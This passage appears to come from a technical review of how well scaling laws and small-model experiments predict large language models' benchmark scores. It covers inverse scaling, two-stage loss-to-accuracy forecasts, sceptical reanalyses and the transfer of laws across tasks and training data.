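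Part of this follows from arithmetic, because if the overall score is flat, gains in some groups must be offset by losses in others. The sorting is also a concern, because results from models that are close to guessing are a poor measure of difficulty. One of the "easiest" questions asks what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The smaller models gave the four options average probabilities of 44%, 30%, 17% and 9%, in the order listed. The first option was correct, so the question may look easy only because these models tend to favour whichever option comes first. The hard example is more persuasive. It asks which way heat doesn't flow, and the smaller models gave more probability to an answer that would be right without the "doesn't" than to the correct one.

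### How much of the training data resembles the task

Under the quanta model, the starting point of a curve would also depend heavily on the data mixture. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, it needs a hundred times as many tokens when the share of text that uses the skill falls to a hundredth. A developer who keeps parameters and tokens in proportion would then need 10,000 times the compute.

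The evidence is consistent on the direction of the effect, but not on its size. In the Apple experiments, models trained on ordinary web pages stayed at chance on mathematics and code at budgets where models trained on a mixture containing both did well. In translation, pretraining on poorly matched languages sometimes made BLEU worse. Du and colleagues point out that Meta's LLaMA-13B can outperform GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute, and attribute this to more training tokens and better filtering. None of these comparisons isolates the amount of task-like text, because other things changed too. The Apple comparison, for instance, added mathematics and code together.

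Training data resembles a test most closely when it contains the test questions themselves. Schaeffer and Schoelkopf's group found that INCITE, one of their five model families, behaved slightly differently from the others, and they suspect contamination of this kind. A contaminated benchmark measures memorisation as well as skill, so its curve can't be used to predict results on new questions.

### When larger models do worse

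On some tasks, accuracy falls as compute grows. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023) ran a public contest to find such tasks and tested the entries on models trained with roughly 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Of 99 submissions, 11 won prizes. People found the winning tasks easy, agreeing with the official answers at least 98% of the time. The researchers sorted the tasks by four likely causes. The table gives one task for each cause, with results for two stronger models, PaLM and GPT-4.

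| Likely cause | Example | Largest PaLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memorised phrase | End the saying "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" | Below chance | Below chance |
| Human errors in the training text | If John has a pet, it is a dog. John has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | Better than mid-sized versions, worse than the smallest | Nearly perfect |
| An easier task that resembles the real one | A beagle is *not* a type of what: dog or pigeon? | Worse than the smallest version | No result |
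| Misleading examples in the prompt | Was a bet with a 94% chance of losing a good decision, given that it happened to win? | Recovers strongly | Performs well |

In the betting task, the prompt contains ten solved examples in which good bets win and bad bets lose. Small models guess at random. At around 10^22 FLOP, models start to do worse than guessing, apparently because they have learned the misleading rule that a winning bet was a good decision.

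Scores can fall even when no ability has been lost. In the task about John's pet, the correct answer to every question was "yes", so a small model that tended to say "yes" would have scored close to 100% without using any logic.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM, which had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As model size increased, accuracy fell and then rose on six of the eleven tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four. They speculate that small models can do neither the real task nor the easier one that resembles it, medium-sized models can do only the easier one, and large models can do the real one. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the four falling curves U-shaped or flat. When the example included step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose with size on four tasks and was close to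 100% at every size on the one about John's pet.

Performance doesn't always recover. GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model at changing the endings of famous phrases. In another task, models had to repeat or capitalise a sentence without following any instructions inside it. Their loss improved up to about 10^21 FLOP, then got worse as they became better at following instructions and began to follow the ones in the sentence. Training models to follow instructions can add to such problems. It made some models more likely to correct a typo that they had been told to copy.

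Longer reasoning can also come with worse answers. In one example from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), a model solved a logic puzzle about eight people in a row after 6,205 tokens of reasoning, but got the same puzzle wrong in an attempt that used 21,774. One pair of attempts is weak evidence, and because the attempts differ in reasoning length rather than model size, they don't extend the contest's curves, which plot model size.

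Researchers still find individual questions on which larger models do worse. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 such problems in standard benchmarks, using Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters. The share ranged from 3.9% of the science and mathematics questions in MMLU to 11.3% of the questions in BoolQ. The paper attributes the worse results to prompting rather than a lack of ability. The reported effect is very large, but selecting problems because they show the effect inevitably makes it look larger.

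The same caution applies to *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text. It used step-by-step reasoning to retest 375 cases in which a smaller model had beaten a larger one. The larger models correctly answered 43.5% of the questions they had previously missed, though they would probably have got some of these right on any retest. In about a quarter of the cases, the smaller model kept a clear lead. Negation also remains difficult. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy changes greatly when the same negation is written with "not" instead of a prefix such as "un-".

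### Which differences are real?

The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic scores is an artefact of measurement, because it disappears when the same answers are scored differently. The information lost by converting a probability into a mark of right or wrong is also an artefact. The mix of easy and hard questions is partly one too, because the benchmark's author chose the proportions, but the order in which models become able to answer the questions reflects how they learn.

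Thresholds in loss, the effect of training data and the effect of misleading cues reflect real differences in what models have learned. So does the way a model divides probability among wrong options, even though it affects the score only through the choice of metric. A model that assigns high probability to one wrong answer has learned something different from one that spreads probability across all of them.

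The curves would differ even with better metrics, because loss, which is measured without marking answers right or wrong, also differs by task. In Held's experiments, the loss fell faster on humanities questions than on science and mathematics questions, although the models, training text and scoring were the same.

Many curves probably have both kinds of cause. GSM8K had the steepest curve in the Apple experiments, and scores on a test that requires several correct steps should start rising late and then rise fast. But models trained only on web pages were scored the same way and never began to improve, so the training data must explain much of where the rise began.

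## How well do small models predict a large model's score on a given task?

Before an expensive training run, a developer can train small models and extrapolate from their scores to predict the large model's score. Extrapolating from small models that used about 1% of the compute has predicted a large model's accuracy to within two points on some tasks, but the same models and method missed by ten points on others. Researchers disagree about which outcome is typical, partly because they count different tasks and models.

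### From compute to loss, and from loss to accuracy

Two-stage prediction first estimates a loss from compute, or from model size and data, and then converts that loss into a score. It uses loss as an intermediate step because loss usually keeps falling smoothly at scales where accuracy hardly changes.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses small models to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models, open models from the Allen Institute for AI. One has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the other has 13 billion and was trained on 5 trillion. The predictions are based on a "ladder" of 16 small models trained on the same data mixture, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 3.2% of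 the compute used for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.3% of that used for the larger one.

They began by measuring a task loss, which is the loss on the correct answer to each question divided by the answer's length in bytes. For each task they fitted it with Hoffmann's formula, using the numbers of parameters N and training tokens D. They then related the loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

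accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, k sets how steep it is, and a and b set its top and bottom. This fit used about 1,400 checkpoints saved while the ladder models trained. Some tasks were so noisy that the fit could go badly wrong, so it also included an artificial point with a loss of 0 and an accuracy of 100%.

For MMLU, the fitted formulas are

L = 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24 + 0.45

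accuracy = 1.00 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

For a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 3.95 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 0.21 + 0.09 + 0.45 = 0.75, and the predicted accuracy is about 51.5%. The real model scored about 49%, and the forecast made with unrounded constants missed by only 0.6 points. Rounding the exponents to two decimals is enough to explain the larger error here, which suggests that these forecasts are sensitive to small changes in the exponents.

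### Where the errors compound

An error in the predicted loss matters most where the sigmoid is steepest. There, a loss that is off by 0.01 changes the predicted accuracy by 2.3 points on HellaSwag, 0.9 on MMLU and 0.5 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. These are the results for the eight tasks, where the percentages are relative errors for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Task | Error in predicted loss | Error in accuracy, given the true loss | Error in accuracy, both stages | Points missed, 7 billion | Points missed, 13 billion |
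|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% | 10.4 | 11.1 |

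The average error is 3.8 points for the smaller target model and 4.2 for the larger. The two stages' errors compound on ARC-Challenge, where errors of about 7% in each stage produce a final error of 17%. On PIQA and Social IQa they partly cancel by chance, so the final forecast is better than either stage alone would suggest, but a forecaster couldn't rely on this for the next model.

A loss that predicts accuracy better can still give a worse forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues found that accuracy also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options, so Bhagia's group tried a loss that takes those options into account. Predicting accuracy from the true value of this loss reduced the average error from 3.6% to 2.75%. But the loss varies so little that a tiny error in predicting it causes a large error in predicted accuracy. On PIQA, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to random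 guessing and a loss of 0.65 to 83% accuracy. On MMLU, using this loss raised the final forecast error to 9 points for the smaller model and 10 for the larger.

They also tried forecasting from the ordinary pretraining loss on web pages. This reduced the error on ARC-Challenge from 10.4 points to 0.9 for the smaller model and lowered the average error for both models, but the forecasts for MMLU and HellaSwag got worse. They still recommend the task loss, because MMLU and HellaSwag have over 10,000 questions each, so their results are the least noisy. This argument is reasonable, but choosing the best loss for each task after seeing the large model's scores is not forecasting.

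Noise in the small models' task loss gives some warning of a poor prediction. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model. The four tasks in the table with the smallest fluctuations are also the four with prediction errors of about two points or less. Across ten tasks, the fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the error in the accuracy stage. But the correlation falls to about 0.33 without Winogrande, one of two tasks they left out of the main results for being noisy.

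### Direct or two-stage?

Bhagia and colleagues also tried to predict accuracy directly from model size and data, but their predictions missed by more than 30 points on average. In contrast, Krajewski and colleagues at Apple found that direct prediction extrapolated better than two-stage prediction.

The formulas probably explain much of this. Bhagia's direct formula combines the two stages into one expression with seven constants, and the group could fit it only to the 16 finished models because intermediate checkpoints were of no use for this purpose. On CommonsenseQA, the fit was so poor that model size had no effect on the predicted score. Krajewski's law has only two constants. A direct fit with few constants can therefore work well, at least when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, as it was in Apple's main comparison. Bhagia's case was harder because the large models had far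 more tokens per parameter than any model in the ladder.

### A forecast needs models that can do the task

In Bhagia's main results, the model scored each answer option separately as a continuation of the question, and the most probable option counted as its answer. The more common test lists the options together and has the model answer with a letter. The ladder models did no better than chance in that format.

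The two OLMo models also scored at chance early in training. Accuracy then rose rapidly on all the tasks at once, after around 70,000 training steps for the smaller model and 20,000 for the larger. Given their batch sizes, that is about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP for the smaller model and 1.3 × 10^22 for the larger. The largest ladder model used 2 × 10^21 FLOP, about a sixth of the compute needed to reach this rise.

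Bhagia's group had to use checkpoints from the large models themselves to forecast accuracy in this format. They predicted final MMLU accuracy to within 0.4 points, but only after half of the training run for the smaller of the two large models and a quarter of the run for the larger. A forecast like this could help a developer decide whether to finish a run, but it comes too late to help them decide whether to start one.

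The size of the ladder of small models affects prediction error in the easier format too. Fitting the curves with only 0.1% of the smaller target model's compute raised the relative error on MMLU from 1.3% to about 12%. Larger ladder models reduced the error more than longer training did.

### GPT-4 and Llama 3

The best-known forecasts come from companies, which extrapolated much further and published much less. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two of them. From models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI predicted its final loss on a private collection of code. From models with at most a thousandth, it predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. The HumanEval forecast was direct:

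−(average of log pass rate) = A/C^α

Averaging the logarithms gives hard problems a lot of weight. Raising a problem's pass rate from 0.1% to 1% improves the average as much as raising it from 10% to 100%. A problem that a model never solves would make the average infinite, so OpenAI kept only problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts.

For GPT-4, OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest HumanEval problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before training ended. The GPT-4 Technical Report describes the forecast for the third-easiest group as very accurate and most of the others as almost as good, but gives no error figures. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted. Because the predictions were registered in advance, they are stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But they cover groups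 of perhaps 25 problems each, measured on an unusual scale, and don't amount to a forecast of GPT-4's overall HumanEval score of 67.0%.

OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, the betting task from the inverse-scaling contest. Scores on this task had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

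*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta predicted the ARC-Challenge score of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Using models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP, Meta first related compute to the loss on correct answers. It then fitted a sigmoid from loss to accuracy. The forecast only slightly underestimated the final score, although the large model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest model used in the first step.

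The forecast was easier than the factor of 3,800 suggests, for two reasons. First, Meta added its older Llama 2 models when fitting the sigmoid. The largest of these had used about a fiftieth of the target's compute, so the accuracy stage had to extrapolate much less far. The sigmoid fitted these models despite their different data mixture and tokenizer. Second, the target was probably near the top of the curve, since its fine-tuned version scored 96.9%, and even a fairly large error in loss changes accuracy very little there. Bhagia's forecasts for the same task, ARC-Challenge, missed by 10 and 11 points at accuracies of roughly 60%.

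### An average is easier to predict than its parts

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. For each collection, they predicted the pretraining loss L from compute C and the number of tokens per parameter M:

L(C, M) = E + (a·M^η + b·M^−η)·C^−η

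Changing M moves the curve up or down but leaves the exponent η alone, so a model trained on unusually many tokens improves with compute at the same rate as the others. To get from loss to the share of wrong answers, they used

error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are constants. They fitted these to six models and predicted the results of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which took about 20 times as much compute as the six together. The table gives the relative errors in the predicted share of wrong answers:

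| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.94% |

Averaging across tasks partly cancels out the irregularities of single tasks, but an error of 0.05% must still be partly due to chance. When Gadre and colleagues removed the largest of the six models from the fit, the error rose to 10.64%. That model had used nearly 90% of the compute in the fit, so without it they were extrapolating by a factor of more than 200 instead of 20.

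HellaSwag is the least accurately predicted task in Gadre's results and one of the most accurately predicted in Bhagia's. The two groups measured error differently, but that doesn't explain the gap, because Bhagia's miss of 1.2 points is about 7% of the error rate, compared with 26% to 82% in Gadre's results. Bhagia's group used a loss specific to HellaSwag, an S-shaped curve and hundreds of checkpoints, while Gadre's used one general loss and six models. Whether a task counts as predictable therefore depends a good deal on the method.

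### The sceptical case

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined Gadre's models on all 46 tasks the group had tested, instead of just the 17 in the average. They counted a task as predictable if its score, after a simple transformation such as taking the exponential of the loss, lay close to a straight line. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met this criterion.

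They sorted the other 28 tasks into five kinds of failure. In inverse scaling, scores get worse as the loss improves, and in nonmonotonic scaling, they change direction. Scores on noisy tasks improve but scatter too much to extrapolate, while trendless tasks show no relation between loss and score. On breakthrough tasks, scores stay flat and then rise steeply along an S-shaped curve.

Lourie and colleagues then showed that the choice of validation data, the held-out text on which researchers measure loss, can reverse a comparison between models. They compared models pretrained on the web pages of C4 with models pretrained on RedPajama, a broader collection that includes source code. On HellaSwag, the two sets of models lie on the same curve with C4 as validation data, but the C4 models look much better at any given loss when the validation data is code in 100 programming languages. On CoQA,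 a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama models look better with C4 as validation data, and the C4 models look better with code.

The scores are the same in both plots. A model that has seen little code has a high loss on code however well it predicts English text, so changing the validation data shifts its points along the loss axis. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses such curves to choose between data mixtures, but it matters much less to a developer who has settled on one mixture and wants to predict a larger model's score.

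Changes to the test itself are harder to dismiss. Lourie's group compared Gadre's results with those of DataDecide, another collection of models, on ten tasks that both had used. Three tasks behaved differently even for models pretrained on C4 in both cases:

- CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in Gadre's results and followed a clean scaling law in DataDecide's.
- MMLU improved in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise were very different.
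- BoolQ had a visible trend in Gadre's results and none in DataDecide's, whose models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal it.

The two testing programs differed in their prompts, the number of worked examples and whether the model saw the answer options. For CommonsenseQA, even the number of options differed. According to an appendix to the study by Lourie and colleagues, the program Gadre's group used also had the wrong answer key for Social IQa, which the program's developers later fixed. Lourie's group left that task out, but errors like this can produce odd curves.

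### Why do the two sides disagree?

The 39% is the share of tasks whose curves Lourie's group classified as straight lines, not the chance that a forecast will succeed. The more optimistic studies instead held back large models and measured how far the predictions missed. The two tests can produce different results. Bhagia and colleagues left out BoolQ, among other tasks, for being noisy, yet their forecast for it missed by only 1.8% in relative terms. A breakthrough task fails Lourie's test because its curve isn't a straight line, but a sigmoid or Krajewski's law might fit it well once some of the models have started to improve on it.

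The optimistic results also cover very different distances, and all of them leave something out. In this table, the distance is the compute of the target model divided by that of the largest model in the fit:

| Forecast | Distance | What it predicted | What it left out | Reported miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski | up to 6.7 | 12 tasks | Most runs less than 5 points above chance | 2.0 points on average |
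| Gadre | about 24 | Average of 17 tasks | 29 tasks | 0.05% to 2.94% |
| Bhagia | about 80 and 200 | 8 tasks | BoolQ and Winogrande | 3.8 and 4.2 points on average |
| OpenAI | at least 1,000 | Groups of Python problems | The 15 hardest problems | No figure |
| Meta | 3,800, or about 50 for the sigmoid | ARC-Challenge | Other benchmarks | "Slightly" too low |

The studies that extrapolate furthest in compute report the fewest tasks, so nobody has shown that small models can predict scores on a wide range of tasks for a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. Bhagia's group came closest in a further test, which used the same ladder to predict the scores of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model trained with nearly 600 times as much compute as the largest ladder model. The errors were larger overall, but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

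Leaving out models and tasks near chance level probably explains more of the disagreement than any other choice. Gadre and colleagues kept a task only if at least one of their models with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance, and 17 of 46 tasks met that condition. The rule is sensible for measuring a trend, because scores near chance are mostly noise, but it removes exactly the tasks that matter to a developer who wants to know when a new ability will appear. These exclusions don't explain all of the disagreement, since CommonsenseQA met Gadre's condition and was still nonmonotonic.

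Training all the models with the same recipe makes scores easier to predict, but it helps less than one might expect. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* contrasts controlled experiments, where accuracy often follows simple power laws, with the noisier results from mixed collections of models. Mixing recipes explains why the C4 models score higher on HellaSwag when loss is measured on code, and why the comparison reverses on CoQA. However, Lourie's group found that most tasks lacked a predictable law even when the pretraining and validation data stayed the same.

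Lourie and colleagues say that scaling laws for tasks are unreliable "under current practice" and that better methods may fix this. Their evidence comes from only two collections of models. The largest model in Gadre's collection was trained with less than 10^22 FLOP, which is less than the OLMo models needed before they could answer multiple-choice questions by letter. Some of the irregular tasks might therefore look regular at a larger scale.

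### Replies and new methods in 2026

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) accepts that scaling laws for tasks have a mixed record, but argues that models with the same perplexity tend to have the same capabilities. If so, the accuracy stage of two-stage prediction has a sound basis. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites contrary evidence from 2023 that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks. It also notes that researchers hadn't tested the earlier forecasting methods on hard reasoning tasks, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. That is a large gap, because the studies above mostly used tasks that strong models mastered years ago.

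Another response is to predict accuracy without choosing a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a sigmoid. The network also worked on model families and tasks that it hadn't seen in training. The sigmoid's error is also fairly low, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most tasks are unpredictable, although an average error can be small simply because many scores barely change. The network requires part of the accuracy curve as input, so it is less useful for a task on which every available model still scores at chance.

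*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts a large model's score on a hard benchmark by giving small models hints. A small model that solves almost none of the problems unaided will solve some with a hint, and its accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help. The method fits accuracy as a function of compute and help, then uses the fitted law to predict how a larger model will score without hints. Its predictions were accurate even when all the small models had scored zero unaided, while a conventional law fitted to the same models' unaided scores predicted too high an accuracy. The method assumes that hints and compute combine in the same way in larger models.

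## Does a scaling law fitted on one task or dataset carry over to another?

The forecasts so far required testing small models on the task being forecast. If scaling laws carried over between tasks, forecasters could skip some of that testing. Carrying over can mean several things. Two tasks might follow the same formula with different constants. They might share an exponent, so that ten times the compute reduces the error on both by the same fraction. A rule might convert a score on one task into a score on the other. Or the tasks might only rank models in the same order.

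A scaling law's formula usually carries over to another task or dataset. Its exponents carry over fairly well between kinds of text but badly between tasks. Rules for converting one loss into another work as long as the training data stays the same. Model rankings agree best when the models are far apart in ability or have had the same preparation for the test.

Error on one task can predict error on another even when the scaling exponent doesn't transfer. For example, if error falls with compute C as C^−0.2 on one task and as C^−0.4 on another, the second error is proportional to the square of the first, so either one predicts the other.

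### One formula, different constants

Krajewski's law fitted twelve tasks with one formula, but each task needed its own constants. A forecaster who expects the formula to hold for a new task has only two constants to estimate, so they need fewer small models, but they still need some.

The most ambitious claim of this kind comes from Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, a November paper from Meta. It offers a single framework for losses, test scores and even the size of a network's parameters, at every point in training. An ordinary scaling law predicts only the loss at the end of training. Bu's group add the path by which the loss gets there. If models of different sizes train on the same number of tokens per parameter, with suitably scaled optimiser settings, their loss curves have almost the same shape after rescaling. Call that shape Φ(x), where x is the fraction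 of training completed and Φ(1) = 1. The loss is then

L = (1 − Φ(x))·L_offset + Φ(x)·(L* + α·C^β)

C is the compute of the full run, L* is the floor on the final loss, L_offset is a constant from the rescaling, and β is negative. At the end of training the first term is zero, which leaves the ordinary scaling law. At any earlier fixed x, the loss is a constant plus a multiple of C^β, so the exponent is the same at every stage. In one set of runs it was −0.091, so ten times the compute leaves about 81% of the reducible loss (the part above the floor), both halfway through training and at the end.

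Bu and colleagues used the formula to forecast the loss of MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters, from a set of much smaller models and the first three of its 95 checkpoints. The average error was 0.34% across a roughly 130-fold gap in compute. Microsoft had already published the law for the final loss, so they only had to fit the shape of the loss curve. Percentage errors also look small when most of the loss is irreducible. By Microsoft's formula, the final loss is about 0.80, of which 0.70 is irreducible, so an error of 0.34% is about 2.5% of the reducible part, which is still very good.

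But the law is universal across model sizes and stages of training, not across tasks. Bu's group fitted a power law to the logarithm of perplexity for LAMBADA, and to log((accuracy − a)/(1 − accuracy)) for HellaSwag, where a is the lowest accuracy expected. Each measure has its own exponent, floor, offset and path. Both forecasts for larger held-out models are for loss, and the law fit some accuracy results poorly, such as those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ARC-Easy.

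*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) argues that even within one benchmark, questions differ so much in difficulty that no single scaling formula fits them all. Its method groups questions on which small models improve in similar ways, so that it can extrapolate each group's performance separately.

### Predicting one loss from another

A rule that converts one loss into another is more useful than a shared formula, because it can turn an existing scaling law into a law for a new dataset. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, looked for such rules using 528 models, 88 on each of six datasets that ranged from ordinary web pages to mathematics and pure code. Everything else in the training recipe stayed the same. They paired models that had the same number of parameters and training tokens but different training text, and found that

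L₁ − E₁ ≈ K·(L₀ − E₀)^κ

L₀ and L₁ are the losses of the two models, each on its own kind of text. E₀ and E₁ are the floors those losses approach, and K and κ are constants to fit. If L₀ − E₀ falls with compute C as C^−γ, then L₁ − E₁ falls as C^−κγ, so κ is the ratio of the second exponent to the first.

Across all pairs of datasets, κ was between 0.88 and 1.13, so the exponent for loss nearly carries over, even from English to code. The remaining difference still matters for extrapolation. If κ is 1.13, halving the reducible loss on the first dataset leaves 46% of the reducible loss on the second, but a forecaster who assumes κ is 1 will expect 50%. K varied more, from 0.55 to 1.72.

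Exponents differ much more between tasks. They differed almost threefold among the twelve Apple benchmarks, but those exponents describe accuracy rather than loss, so the comparison is loose. Held and colleagues measured loss on MMLU, and on one training collection the exponent for the humanities was about one and a half times that for science and mathematics.

The rule can greatly reduce the training needed to get a scaling law for a new dataset. Brandfonbrener's group fitted a law to 88 models trained on one dataset, then translated it to another using only eight small models trained there. On average, the translated law explained 98.6% to 99.1% of the variation in loss among all 88 models on the new dataset, almost as much as a law fitted to all 88. A new law fitted only to the eight small models explained between 45% and 97.5%.

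The same formula also relates a model's training loss to its loss on other text or on test questions. Here κ determines whether equal drops in training loss lower the test loss by more or less as the model improves. Suppose K is 1 and the training loss falls from 0.6 above its floor to 0.4, then to 0.2. If κ is 1.5, returns diminish, and the test loss falls by 0.21 and then 0.16. If κ is 0.5, returns increase, and it falls by 0.14 and then 0.19. Models trained on web pages with little code showed diminishing returns when tested on code, while most multiple-choice tasks showed increasing returns. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that the multiple-choice questions resemble rare parts of the training text, which models learn late.

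The lowest test loss a model can reach also depends on its training text. Even an ideal model trained only on web pages would have a higher loss on code than one trained on code. The fitted curves imply such a gap even between datasets that look alike, so more compute can't fully make up for unsuitable training data.

To test the method on tasks, Brandfonbrener and colleagues predicted the loss of models with 3.3 billion parameters on the correct answers to test questions. These models used 10^21 FLOP, about 20 times the largest budget in the fit. The forecaster had eight small models trained on the new dataset, and a few small models and one large one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The table gives the average relative errors over five new datasets:

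| Task | Predicted from training loss on FineWeb-Edu | Predicted from task loss of FineWeb-Edu models | Predicted from compute alone | Assuming the new data changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 9.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2% | 17.6% | 14.3% | 24.8% |
| MMLU humanities | 2.8% | 23.1% | 4.4% | 11.0% |
| MMLU science and mathematics | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 11.5% |

Predicting from training loss is the safest choice, but it is only modestly better than predicting from compute alone, and it requires an already trained large model. Predicting one task loss from another works well on HellaSwag and badly on the MMLU humanities questions, probably because both losses are noisy. A 10% error in loss is significant. When Bhagia's group mispredicted the ARC-Easy loss by 13%, their accuracy forecast was off by eight points.

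The rule that a model's test loss depends only on its training loss also can't be exact. If it were, the model size with the lowest training loss at a given compute budget would also be the best size for every test. But Roberts's group found that, at the same budget, the best model size is larger for knowledge questions than for code. This contradiction matters little in practice because loss changes slowly around the best size.

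### The training text decides the rule

A scaling law fitted on one family of models might fail on another because the architecture, optimiser or data differs. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested these possibilities in *LLMs on the Line* with more than 6,000 checkpoints, changing one factor at a time. Changing the pretraining text greatly shifted the curve that relates training loss to test loss. Changing the tokenizer or architecture shifted it slightly, and changing the model size, context length or usual optimiser settings hardly shifted it.

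The next table compares models of about 420 million parameters trained on roughly 8 billion tokens. Llama is a transformer, the usual design for language models. Mamba is a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. The figures are losses, so lower is better.

| Pretraining text | Architecture | General text, average | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
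|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.01 | 5.27 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 3.02 | 5.73 | 2.24 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 3.23 | 6.07 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 3.26 | 5.96 | 4.46 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 2.94 | 6.34 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 2.95 | 6.25 | 5.33 |

Models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on C4 have almost the same loss on general text. The C4 models are slightly better on HellaSwag, but their MMLU loss is more than twice as high. A rule for predicting MMLU from HellaSwag that was fitted on one set of models would be badly wrong for the other. The Pile models have the lowest loss on general text but the highest loss on HellaSwag, so a lower loss on general text doesn't guarantee a better result on a particular task.

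The exact MMLU figures are somewhat uncertain, because FineWeb-Edu models with about an eighth fewer parameters had losses of 3.26 and 3.52, a surprisingly large change for such a small difference in size. C4 models of that size had losses of about 5.45, so the effect of the data remains. The two ARC-Easy losses for FineWeb-Edu show that the effect of architecture isn't always negligible.

These rules apply to loss and may not hold for accuracy. The Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu never scored above chance on ARC-Challenge, although their loss on its correct answers followed the curve well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also did not fine-tune their models. Tay's group did, and found that models with similar pretraining losses could score quite differently after fine-tuning, depending on their shape.

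### How much data is pretraining worth?

An older line of work measured transfer in units of data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained models to predict Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on English text. They defined the effective data transferred, D_T, as the extra Python that a model of the same size would have needed, without pretraining, to reach the same loss. When Python was scarce, it followed

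D_T = k·D_F^α·N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. For pretraining on English, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. A model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python therefore gains the equivalent of about 140 million more characters, nearly 500 times what it was given. Hernandez's group estimated about 1,000 times for this case from the measured losses, so the formula gives only the right order of magnitude.

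Because β is about twice α, making the model ten times larger increases the gain from pretraining about as much as using a hundred times more Python. When half the pretraining text was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096, but β, the exponent on model size, stayed at 0.38 and so carried over from one pretraining dataset to the other. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that β depends on the architecture and the target data, while α measures how far apart the two datasets are. They tested only Python as the target, so this is still a guess.

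Pretraining could also hurt performance. When there was plenty of Python data, small models trained from scratch did better than those pretrained on English, an effect the paper calls ossification. The training settings came from earlier work on ordinary text, and better settings might have removed the effect.

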